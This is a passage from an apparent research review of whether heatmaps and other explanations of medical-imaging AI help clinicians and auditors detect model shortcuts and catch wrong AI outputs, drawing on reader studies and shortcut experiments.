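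The study measured how well heatmaps located disease only on X-rays where the network had correctly found it. That was fair to the heatmap methods, but the cases that matter for oversight are those where the network is wrong. Heatmaps also matched the reference better when the network was more confident, so they may be least accurate in the doubtful cases where a radiologist most wants a second opinion. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* quotes the team as saying that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

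### Finding a fault without knowing what to look for

The researchers in the studies above knew where the disease was, but a radiologist or inspector looking for a hidden fault in a model usually doesn't know what form it will take. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults in networks to see whether explanations would reveal them. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate age groups. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays made it answer "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

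The heatmaps of a faulty network highlighted the tag fairly well when an X-ray contained it. They were poor at revealing the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it. Heatmaps of sound networks also tended to highlight the tag, although those networks had not used it, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a fault. On X-rays without the tag, the heatmaps gave no clear sign of the fault because there was no tag to highlight. This matters because a hospital's own X-rays may lack the tag that the training hospital used.

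The researchers then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend networks that recognised dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some learned in advance that a network might rely on a false cue.

| Information shown with the predictions | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, with warning | Faulty network, with warning |
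|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores, which measure reliance on a named feature such as stripes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The training images with the most influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These are median ratings. Without a warning or an explanation, people rated the faulty network as highly as the sound one. Heatmaps and concept scores helped somewhat, lowering the faulty network's rating to 3, but that is not a rejection. The influential training images lowered both ratings equally, so they made people more doubtful but no better at telling the networks apart. Only people who had a warning and saw concept scores rejected the faulty network.

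Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no method was effective for people who had not been warned. That slightly understates how well the heatmaps did, but a middling rating would probably not keep a faulty product out of a hospital. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better than these participants did with images of dogs, because they know which parts of an image have no medical meaning. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also challenges the general conclusion, reporting that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown cues by its own measure. But a statistical measure can detect differences between maps that a person might not notice.

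### Newer maps and written explanations

The weaknesses persist in more recent work. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist assessed 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to its core. Attention maps from a transformer, a newer type of network, did better. This is useful progress for a radiologist who wants help finding the lesion, but it again tests whether the maps locate the lesion, not whether they show what the model used.

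*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* comes closer to testing whether saliency maps show what the model used. The researchers kept only the parts of a chest X-ray that ranked highest on a saliency map and measured how well the network could still make its prediction. The best method scored 0.735. Keeping random parts of the image scored 0.683, and Grad-CAM scored only 0.594, even though its maps looked more focused to the researchers. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the areas Grad-CAM highlighted were less useful to the network than random areas. The researchers advise caution about the measure, which is reasonable because a network trained on whole X-rays may behave oddly when most of the image is missing.

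Many studies do not test whether an explanation shows what the model used. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 review, included 14 studies. Five judged their explanations only by whether they looked plausible. Seven measured explanation quality on their own data and two on outside data. None tested how the explanations affected people reading mammograms. In one comparison the review covers, Grad-CAM scored only 0.41 on whether the hottest point of its heatmap fell on the lesion.

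Vision-language models, which take in an image and produce text, can give a reason in words, such as that a scan shows fresh blood along the inside of the skull. This is easier to understand than a coloured patch, but the model could have learned from thousands of radiology reports that such a sentence usually accompanies the word "haemorrhage", and it might write the sentence even if something else led it to that diagnosis.

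Some tests for heatmaps do not work for text explanations. Randomising the model's weights would be pointless because the model could no longer write a sentence. Checking whether the text names the correct part of the brain would again test only location. Altering the image would be more informative. If removing a hospital tag reversed the diagnosis, but the original explanation had mentioned only blood, the explanation had left out something the model used. A manufacturer could run this test on many scans before sale, but it would first have to think of testing the tag.

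### How specialists exposed shortcuts

Researchers have found shortcuts in medical models, sometimes with help from heatmaps. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so a network could score well just by recognising the hospital.

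The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a network would rank an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking the X-rays only by hospital scored 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same places but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The researchers trained a separate network to recognise the hospital, and its heatmaps highlighted one possible cue, a metal token that staff place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right. But this did not show that the pneumonia network used the token. An experiment without heatmaps gave better evidence that such networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The researchers varied how common pneumonia was at each of the two hospitals in the training data. With equal rates, a network scored 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When almost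 all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641.

The researchers found another cue by looking through the X-rays directly. Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, and the archive stored their images with inverted colours.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of network that several teams had reported as highly accurate at detecting COVID-19 on X-rays. Its positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so the network could use any difference between the sources as a clue to the diagnosis. It lost half of its predictive performance when the researchers tested it on X-rays from elsewhere. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image.

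DeGrave and colleagues then trained other networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks altered the lungs but often added or removed markers as well. Finally, the researchers swapped the markers between positive and negative X-rays. This changed the COVID-19 network's output more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

The swap is the most convincing part of the study. Heatmaps can highlight a tag that a network ignores, so the highlighted markers alone would have left doubt about whether the network used them. They were useful because they suggested which experiment to run.

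DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. They pointed out that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex equally well in both sets of X-rays, so if men were more likely to test positive in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test. This is a strong argument for using explanations to inspect a model before sale, but it does not show that a radiologist should see a heatmap with every result.

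### One scan or two hundred

An auditor, meaning someone at a manufacturer, regulator or hospital who inspects the model itself, can learn more from unreliable heatmaps than a clinician can, because the auditor can examine many of them together. Suppose, for illustration, that one network in ten wrongly relies on the left-right marker on X-rays, and that heatmaps highlight the marker on 65% of X-rays when a network has this fault and on 40% when it does not. A radiologist who sees a highlighted marker on one X-ray should raise the estimated probability of a fault from 10% to only about 15%. An auditor who examines 200 X-rays would expect about 130 highlighted markers from a faulty network and 80 from a sound one, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

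Checking more images does not help if the explanation method makes the same mistake every time. A metal marker has sharp edges, so a method that behaves like an edge detector would highlight it on all 200 X-rays, regardless of what the network used. An auditor can test whether the network relies on the marker by removing it and checking whether the output changes. A radiologist working through a reading list doesn't have the time or software to do that.

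Auditors need more than time and access to find a model's shortcuts. The people who judged the dog-breed networks were in effect auditors, since they had to decide whether to recommend a model, and most did not reject the faulty one. DeGrave and colleagues knew from poor results elsewhere that something was wrong, and earlier work had already shown that networks could exploit text on X-rays. An auditor without such hints would need to alter or separate the images for each likely shortcut, such as markers, tubes, scanner types and patient positioning.

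The rules on imaging AI mostly direct explanations to clinicians and hospitals. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, concerns whether hospitals can interpret a system's output. A rule based on shortcut studies would instead require manufacturers to search for shortcuts before sale, confirm them by altering images, and report the results to the regulator or notified body. Radiologists would then need only the practical conclusion, for example that the software is unreliable on X-rays from portable scanners.

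### The "false hope" argument and its replies

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021), a widely discussed paper, argues that current methods are unlikely to achieve what supporters expected of them in decisions about individual patients: winning health workers' trust, showing how models reach their decisions and reducing bias. A clinician with one patient often cannot judge whether an explanation makes sense, and has to fall back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for understanding a model in general.

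Interpreting a heatmap by intuition can easily give false reassurance. For example, a radiologist who sees colour over the lower right lung and notices a faint shadow there might assume that the network responded to the shadow. It may have responded to the edge of the heart or to a wire crossing the same area. The assumption makes the radiologist more confident in the output, although the heatmap has not shown that the network used the shadow.

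In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also from 2021, Babic and colleagues applied a similar argument to regulation. Many FDA-authorised AI devices use models that people cannot interpret directly, so requiring explanations would for now mean adding a second procedure to rationalise the model's output after the fact. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", because users wrongly believe they understand the model better.

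Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply to seven such criticisms. They accept that explanations can be unfaithful and that users can misread them, but argue that every technology fails sometimes and that the remedy is better methods and training. They note that researchers often misuse p-values, and that this is not a good reason to abandon significance tests. Training could stop radiologists from treating a heatmap as proof, but it could not teach them to recognize unfaithful heatmaps, because nothing in the picture shows which ones are unfaithful.

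Another criticism is that medicine should judge AI by whether it works in trials, as it judges drugs whose mechanisms are unknown. Cinà and colleagues call this a false choice, since a model can have both a thorough evaluation and an explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins. DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 study supports this reply, because they found the problem without putting a patient at risk. Ghassemi and colleagues' argument about individual patients does not address this benefit, which is to developers and auditors.

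Cinà and colleagues concede much of the criticism of explanations for individual patients when the explanations concern images. If a map highlights a kidney, they write, nobody can be sure that the model recognised it as a kidney. Their counterexample comes from patient records, where an input can have meaning by itself, unlike a pixel. When an explanation singles out a patient's glucose level, a doctor knows what glucose means and can consider whether it is a sensible reason.

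*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, reports critics' objection that a simple explanation cannot represent a model with millions of parameters. Defenders reply that the ideal gas law is also a simplification, yet it helps people understand real gases. This is a fair answer to the claim that explanations must be complete. But physicists know that the gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure and can allow for it, whereas radiologists have no comparable guide to when a heatmap will be wrong.

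Some researchers avoid the problem by building networks whose explanations are part of the calculation, as in six of the 14 mammography studies. Such a network might compare a lesion with stored examples and base its score on the similarities. Its explanation would then describe a real step in the calculation, though a radiologist might still misunderstand which similarities the network used. An explanation, faithful or not, improves oversight only if it leads radiologists to reject more wrong outputs, which the tests of faithfulness did not measure.

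## Whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors

To show whether explanations lead clinicians to reject more wrong outputs, a reader study must include cases where the AI is wrong, compare readers who see only the AI's output with readers who also see an explanation, and report results for correct and wrong outputs separately. Few studies do all of this. In a large experiment that did, explanations made no clear difference when the AI was wrong, though the researchers could not rule out a useful benefit. Two small experiments reported gains from designs that made readers weigh one answer against another.

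### What a fair test needs

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested 222 physicians on chest X-rays. The researchers gave them written advice with each X-ray, labeled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist, and sometimes added a mark showing where the problem was. With the mark, emergency and internal medicine doctors were 5.7% more accurate. Radiologists were 3.4% more accurate, but that difference could be due to chance.

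This result is weaker evidence for explanations than it looks, because all of the advice was correct. Anything that made the physicians more willing to agree with the advice would have raised their scores, even if it also made them more willing to accept a wrong answer. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation, which the researchers acknowledge.

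Researchers also need to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the output it explains. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The map accounted for less than one percentage point of the six-point gain, and its effect was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the map, 31% were wrong.

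Ud Din and colleagues are inconsistent about this experiment in their review. They note that the map added nothing significant, but they also list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among 23 positive results for decision-making. Some of the other 22 may have the same problem, so the total of 23 is a poor guide to what explanations contribute.

### How much harm wrong suggestions do

Knowing how much harm wrong suggestions do helps in judging whether explanations reduce it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of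 the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to the error detection rate. The true rate may be a little higher, because a radiologist could reject the suggested rating and then choose a different wrong one. Even so, the least experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating in about four in five cases where the suggestion was wrong, so a good explanation might have prevented many errors.

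The gap between the columns somewhat overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it compares them with correct suggestions, which helped radiologists, rather than with unaided reading. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the British breast-screening programme interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

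Those readers were reacting to the absence of a prompt, so an explanation attached to the software's prompts could not have warned them. The same is true of a bleed that BriefCase fails to flag. A manufacturer could display a map for every examination, including those the AI classifies as normal, but readers would then have many more explanations to look at, and almost none would reveal an error.

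According to Sánchez, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. This suggests that much of the problem comes from how people respond to advice when they are unsure. If so, explaining how an algorithm works may not address it.

### A faulty model with its fault on display

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a randomised experiment in which some AI outputs were wrong and one group of clinicians received no explanations. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause in each case.

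The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy, in percentage points |
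|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard model, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not (the table gives 2.2 because of rounding), with a 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations could therefore have had no effect, made the biased model's harm up to about a quarter worse, or undone up to almost two-thirds of it. They are unlikely to have come close to fully protecting clinicians from the biased model.

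In earlier tests, heatmaps could fail to reveal a shortcut because they did not show what the model used. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the explanations did show this. For the biased model, they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had expected participants to notice the model's incorrect behavior and stop relying on it. A heatmap can therefore show a fault clearly without leading the clinician to reject the output.

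One possible reason is that most of these clinicians do not read X-rays for a living and may not have known what to make of colour outside the lungs. Another is that some may have read the prediction and ignored the picture. Radiologists might have done better, but the experiment is a fair test of how explanations work for the hospital doctors who often look at an X-ray before the radiologist's report arrives.

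The Hospitalist also reports that the biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy mainly by lowering their specificity, so they more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. A clinician might, for example, have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia to a patient who had only heart failure. Explanations did little to correct these false positives. The accuracy figures do not measure how often clinicians caught the model's errors, because each figure averages three diagnoses per patient and the biased model was not necessarily wrong about all three.

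### Marked regions and example images

A second large experiment, by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other US institutions, compared two kinds of explanation. In 2022 they recruited 220 physicians: 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, then saw a suggested diagnosis for each, which they could accept, edit or discard. Six suggestions were correct and two were wrong.

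Some physicians saw boxes on the X-ray marking the regions that had supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis, while others saw a typical example of the suggested condition beside the patient's X-ray. When the AI's suggestion was correct, physicians reached the right diagnosis in 92.8% of readings with marked regions and 85.3% with example images, a statistically significant difference. When it was wrong, they did so in only 23.6% of readings with marked regions and 26.1% with example images, and the difference was not statistically significant.

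Pooling these results would hide the failure to catch errors. Overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If *w* is that share, the two displays give:

marked regions = 92.8 × (1 − *w*) + 23.6 × *w*

example images = 85.3 × (1 − *w*) + 26.1 × *w*

Accuracy with marked regions is 7.5 points higher when the AI is right and 2.5 points lower when it is wrong. Marked regions therefore give higher overall accuracy as long as 7.5 × (1 − *w*) is greater than 2.5 × *w*, which is true when the AI is wrong in fewer than 75% of cases. The next table shows the results of the formulas at three error rates and adds a reader who copies every suggestion.

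| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Copying every suggestion | Marked regions | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% |
| 25%, as in the experiment | 75.0% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| 75% | 25.0% | 40.9% | 40.9% |

A hospital that picked the display with the highest overall accuracy would pick marked regions at any plausible AI error rate, even though marked regions did not help physicians catch more errors. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, physicians using either display would be less accurate than someone who always accepted the AI's suggestion, because they would sometimes reach a wrong diagnosis after a correct suggestion. These are projections, and physicians might behave differently if the AI were wrong less often.

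The researchers measured trust by how quickly each physician came to agree with the AI, and described fast agreement as "reliance without verification". When physicians saw marked regions, they agreed faster whether the suggestion was correct or wrong, and spent about four seconds less on the advice. This may explain why marked regions helped only with correct suggestions. Faster agreement is helpful when the AI is right, as it was for most of the suggestions.

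The finding on wrong suggestions is less certain than the one on correct suggestions. It comes from 191 readings with marked regions and 238 with example images. A rough calculation that treats the readings as independent suggests that marked regions could be anywhere from 11 points worse to 6 points better than example images. Results varied from case to case. When the AI wrongly reported pneumonia on a normal X-ray, 6 of 28 physicians with marked regions gave the right answer, compared with 11 of 28 with example images. When it labeled a broken rib as a lung nodule, the figures were 6 of 27 and 2 of 31.

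All the physicians in this experiment saw some kind of explanation, so it cannot show whether either kind was better than none. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison by giving radiologists correct and incorrect suggestions on mammograms with no explanation, a partial one or an extensive one. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the experiment covered 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, and heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical information.

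Another experiment mentioned in the same review tracked where physicians looked. They paid no more attention to the explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. If they had been using the explanations to check the advice, they would probably have looked longer at those that did not fit the patient.

### More trust and few tests of safety

Ud Din and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2025 and reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it, seven had mixed results, one found no effect and one found a decrease.

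More trust does not necessarily mean better oversight. The only decrease came from a prostate MRI study in which ten radiologists lost trust because the explanations located lesions badly. Ud Din and colleagues count this as a negative result, but the radiologists were right to become more cautious if the poor explanations came from a poor model. If the model was good and only the explanations were bad, their distrust could have led them to reject correct outputs. Readers cannot determine from a trust score which of these was the case.

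Clinicians' ratings of their own understanding are unreliable too. In one study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six types of AI output and often rated their understanding higher than their measured comprehension. A manufacturer could therefore get high ratings for an explanation that users had misunderstood.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for example by deliberately including wrong predictions or by separating the results for correct and wrong predictions.

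| Explanation tested | Clinicians | Main result | Rating in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | 16 | Accuracy rose without signs of complacency | Positive |
| Arguments for and against a diagnosis | 10 | Accuracy rose and trust matched the AI's reliability better | Positive |
| Scores for visible features, with typical examples | 6 | Confidence rose in both correct and wrong predictions | Mixed |
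| Coloured saliency maps | 16 | Accuracy did not improve | No effect |
| Increasingly detailed information about a suspected breast cancer | 28 | Accuracy fell below that with the simplest AI output | Negative |
| Three kinds of explanation for predicted hospital admission | 10 | Clinicians agreed with 86% of predictions, half of which were wrong | Negative |

Together, these studies included at most 86 clinicians. The 2025 breast cancer experiment gives the clearest evidence of harm, because it compared the AI's output alone with versions that added increasingly detailed explanations. The simplest version showed only how confident the AI was. Later versions added a map of the suspected tumour and then a more detailed map. Clinicians found the system harder to understand as the detail increased. They trusted it about as much as before, but their diagnoses were less accurate.

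The review also leaves out some of the larger experiments, including those from Michigan and Johns Hopkins and the one by Gaube and colleagues. Ud Din and colleagues excluded studies whose explanations came from people, which would rule out at least the Johns Hopkins experiment. That rule is reasonable for a review of working explanation methods, but it removed evidence on the more basic question of how clinicians respond to an explanation when the AI is wrong.

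### What the emergency department study measured

Evidence from real patients would be especially valuable, but the emergency care study that Ud Din and colleagues highlight cannot support their claim that physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing heatmaps.

*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes software introduced in two Californian emergency departments during the first wave of the pandemic. The software coloured each chest X-ray according to the probability of pneumonia at every point. The researchers asked physicians three short questions about 202 of the X-rays. For 41 of them (20%), the physician said the overlay had contributed to a decision. Six of those responses mentioned the final diagnosis, 12 the treatment plan and 11 further tests. Several physicians said they had ordered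 a COVID-19 test because of the software and that the result was positive.

The researchers did not record diagnoses before and after physicians saw the overlay, so the survey cannot show that diagnoses stayed the same. They also did not record whether the software was right about each patient. A physician whom the overlay misled would have answered "yes", as would one whom it helped. Participation was voluntary, so those who answered may have been unusually keen on the software or unusually critical of it.

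The overlay was the software's output, like the box that detection software draws around a nodule. It gave no reason for the probabilities it showed, so it was arguably not an explanation.

### What the 86% figure means

The 86% in the table is an average over correct and wrong predictions. Ud Din and colleagues write that clinicians complied with 86% of predictions "even on deliberately misclassified cases", which could be misread as meaning that they accepted 86% of the wrong ones.

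It comes from Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*. They asked ten Italian clinicians whether they agreed with predictions about which COVID-19 patients needed to go into hospital. Each clinician saw five correct predictions followed by five wrong ones, making 100 judgements in all, 50 of them on wrong predictions. The clinicians agreed 86 times. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted 36 of the wrong ones:

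lowest possible acceptance of wrong predictions = (86 − 50) ÷ 50 = 72%

The clinicians therefore caught at most 28% of the AI's errors, and less than that if they rejected any correct predictions. This is similar to the results from the Johns Hopkins experiment and from the less experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

Bergomi and colleagues did not have a group without explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations raised or lowered agreement. The clinicians always saw the correct predictions first, which gave them time to build trust. The study counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic. Some of those patients were probably borderline, and agreeing to send one home is a less serious failure than missing a bleed.

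The study is also only partly about images, because the model worked from a table of information about each patient, including age, blood tests and a few measurements taken from a chest X-ray. One of the explanations was SHAP, which scores each item in the table by how far it pushed the prediction towards hospital or home. Doctors know what these inputs mean, as they do with the glucose level in Cinà and colleagues' example. The clinicians still accepted most of the wrong predictions, which suggests that clearer inputs alone will not solve the problem.

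### Designs that made readers compare

Both of the positive safety studies in the review encouraged clinicians to compare possible answers. In the 2024 study, 16 readers saw past cases similar to the patient's, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with a larger gain among specialists. In the 2025 study, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, a format the researchers called "judicial". They were more accurate than with the usual single prediction and better at judging when to trust the system.

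For a head CT, software of this kind might show two earlier scans with similar bright streaks, one caused by blood and the other by calcium. The radiologist would have to decide which one the new scan resembles more. A heatmap would only draw attention to the streak, and the radiologist could accept the AI's answer without considering calcium.

Ud Din and colleagues think this kind of active comparison explains the results, and conclude that explanations based on examples are more promising than heatmaps. The evidence for examples in general is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The study that found more confidence in both correct and wrong predictions also used examples, together with scores for visible features. Ud Din and colleagues discuss it under heatmap-type methods, although their own classification puts it with the example-based ones, where it would have made the record for examples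 look less consistent.

Their main evidence for example-based explanations is a study of 118 people who saw either heatmaps or counterfactual images, which are altered to reverse the AI's answer. People who saw the counterfactual images understood, trusted and liked the system more. But the participants were not medical experts, and the study compared the explanations only with each other, not with the AI's answer alone.

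The example images in the Johns Hopkins experiment did not clearly help physicians catch errors either. The images showed only the diagnosis the AI had suggested. If the AI wrongly suggested pneumonia, the physician saw a typical case of pneumonia, which made the wrong diagnosis easier to imagine without bringing the right one to mind. Examples may help only when they also illustrate an alternative. No experiment described here has tested this directly, by giving some readers examples of one diagnosis and others examples of two.

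Sánchez offers a more general hypothesis, based on how hard an AI's output is to check. If software marks a possible growth during a colonoscopy, the doctor can look at the spot and decide. If it states a diagnosis, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making one unaided. On this account, a box around a suspected lung nodule helps a radiologist dismiss it when the box contains only a blood vessel. But if the AI had marked a real shadow and named the wrong disease, the box would not help, because the radiologist would look inside and find the expected shadow.

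The gains from the two comparison designs are encouraging but small. An increase from 78.8% to 80.9% is about two more correct answers per hundred, and the review gives no separate error detection rate for either study. Both studies have the same lead author, Cabitza, so other groups need to repeat them. The designs also take time. A radiologist could reasonably study two comparison cases for a difficult mammogram, but not for each of a hundred normal ones.

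### Other recent studies and written advice

Several other studies of radiologists measured attitudes more than errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), ten specialists from eight British institutions judged how far lung cancer had spread, with help from a simulated AI. All three kinds of explanation made them more willing to adopt the system than they were without one. They also rated the explanations as useful for confirming or challenging its recommendations. These specialists believed explanations could help them catch errors, but the clinicians in the Michigan experiment mostly did not use explanations that way.

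*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* examined radiologists' decisions. They assessed CT scans for lung nodules, then saw the AI's findings and could revise their answers. In 140 assessments, they changed their list of nodules 27 times, their estimate of the chance of cancer 32 times and their recommended follow-up 12 times. The type of AI output did not significantly affect these changes.

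Most of the revisions pointed to more disease. Radiologists added nodules to 23 of the 27 lists they changed and raised 24 of the 32 cancer-risk estimates they changed. They became more confident in their listed nodules in 75 assessments, far more than the 27 in which they changed the list. If the AI had missed the same nodule as the radiologist, its agreement would have made the radiologist more confident in an incomplete list.

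*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* is a study of four readers, one of them a trainee, who classified suspicious breast lesions as benign or malignant. Ud Din and colleagues rate it as having a high risk of bias. The result would need repeating before anyone relied on it, because there were only four readers and they had already classified the same 200 images twice before the final stage.

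Written reasons from a language model may be more persuasive than a heatmap. Sánchez describes a randomised trial, outside imaging, in which 44 physicians could consult a language model about six written cases. For about half of the physicians, the model's suggestions contained serious errors in three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, although everyone in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, much longer than most hospitals could offer. The course did not prevent the harm, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced it.

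### From the experiment to the reading room

Many of these experiments used a simulated AI. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, three radiologists created the explanations to look like those of an accurate system. The displays were clear and realistic, but no model produced them, so they could not be faithful or unfaithful to a model's reasoning. The experiment therefore tested how physicians respond to a plausible explanation. A real heatmap for a wrong output might be less plausible, which could make physicians suspicious. However, the Michigan results suggest that clinicians often fail to notice when an explanation is implausible.

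The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than most products on sale. Its suggestions were wrong in 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' main test, a quarter of the Johns Hopkins cases and half of Bergomi and colleagues' cases, compared with about 5% of outputs in Aidoc's own test of its brain-bleed software. A radiologist who keeps running into errors may become more careful, so the experiments could overstate how many errors people catch in practice. They could also understate it, because a radiologist who has used one product for a year may have learned where it tends to fail, which no participant could do in an hour. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

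Participants also had less at stake than at work. No patient would suffer if they accepted a wrong suggestion, so some may have checked less carefully. But they also had no urgent scans waiting and no phone calls to answer, which may have made careful checking easier.

Including inexperienced readers probably made the results look worse. Of the 220 physicians in the Johns Hopkins experiment, 166 were still in specialist training. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists gave the right answer after a wrong suggestion more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but even the very experienced group was wrong more than half the time. Bergomi and colleagues, by contrast, found that agreement with the AI rose with years of experience, though with ten clinicians this could easily be chance.

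Experience may also change which explanations help. At Johns Hopkins, when the AI's suggestion was correct, marked regions had an advantage among radiologists only if the AI's reported confidence was low, and among other physicians only if it was high. A display that helps an emergency doctor may therefore do little for the radiologist who reads the same X-ray later. The experiment had too few wrong suggestions to show whether the same is true of catching errors.

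Small samples are the most serious weakness, and the easiest to fix. The median study in the review had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. If readers caught 25% of wrong outputs without an explanation and 35% with a good one, a study would need about 330 readings of wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Bergomi and colleagues had 50 such readings in total.

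A manufacturer could get 330 readings of wrong outputs per group by recruiting 33 radiologists for each group and showing each of them ten wrong outputs mixed with a larger number of correct ones. It would need somewhat more readings than that, because readings by the same person tend to be alike. This would be a substantial study, but the Michigan and Johns Hopkins researchers each recruited more than 200 clinicians, and a company that already has to run a reader study for FDA could add a group that sees no explanation.

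## What evidence from clinical use after clearance shows

Public safety records cannot show whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors in everyday work. The main US database of device problems holds very few reports about software that analyzes images, and the reports have no field for whether the clinician saw an explanation. Recalls identify product faults but provide little information about the people checking the software's output. Large studies of older mammography software followed readers in routine practice and found no overall benefit from the marks it placed on images.

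### How a report reaches MAUDE

FDA collects reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They usually have 30 days to report, or five working days when the public needs urgent protection. Events caused by poor design, poor labelling or user error can also be reportable.

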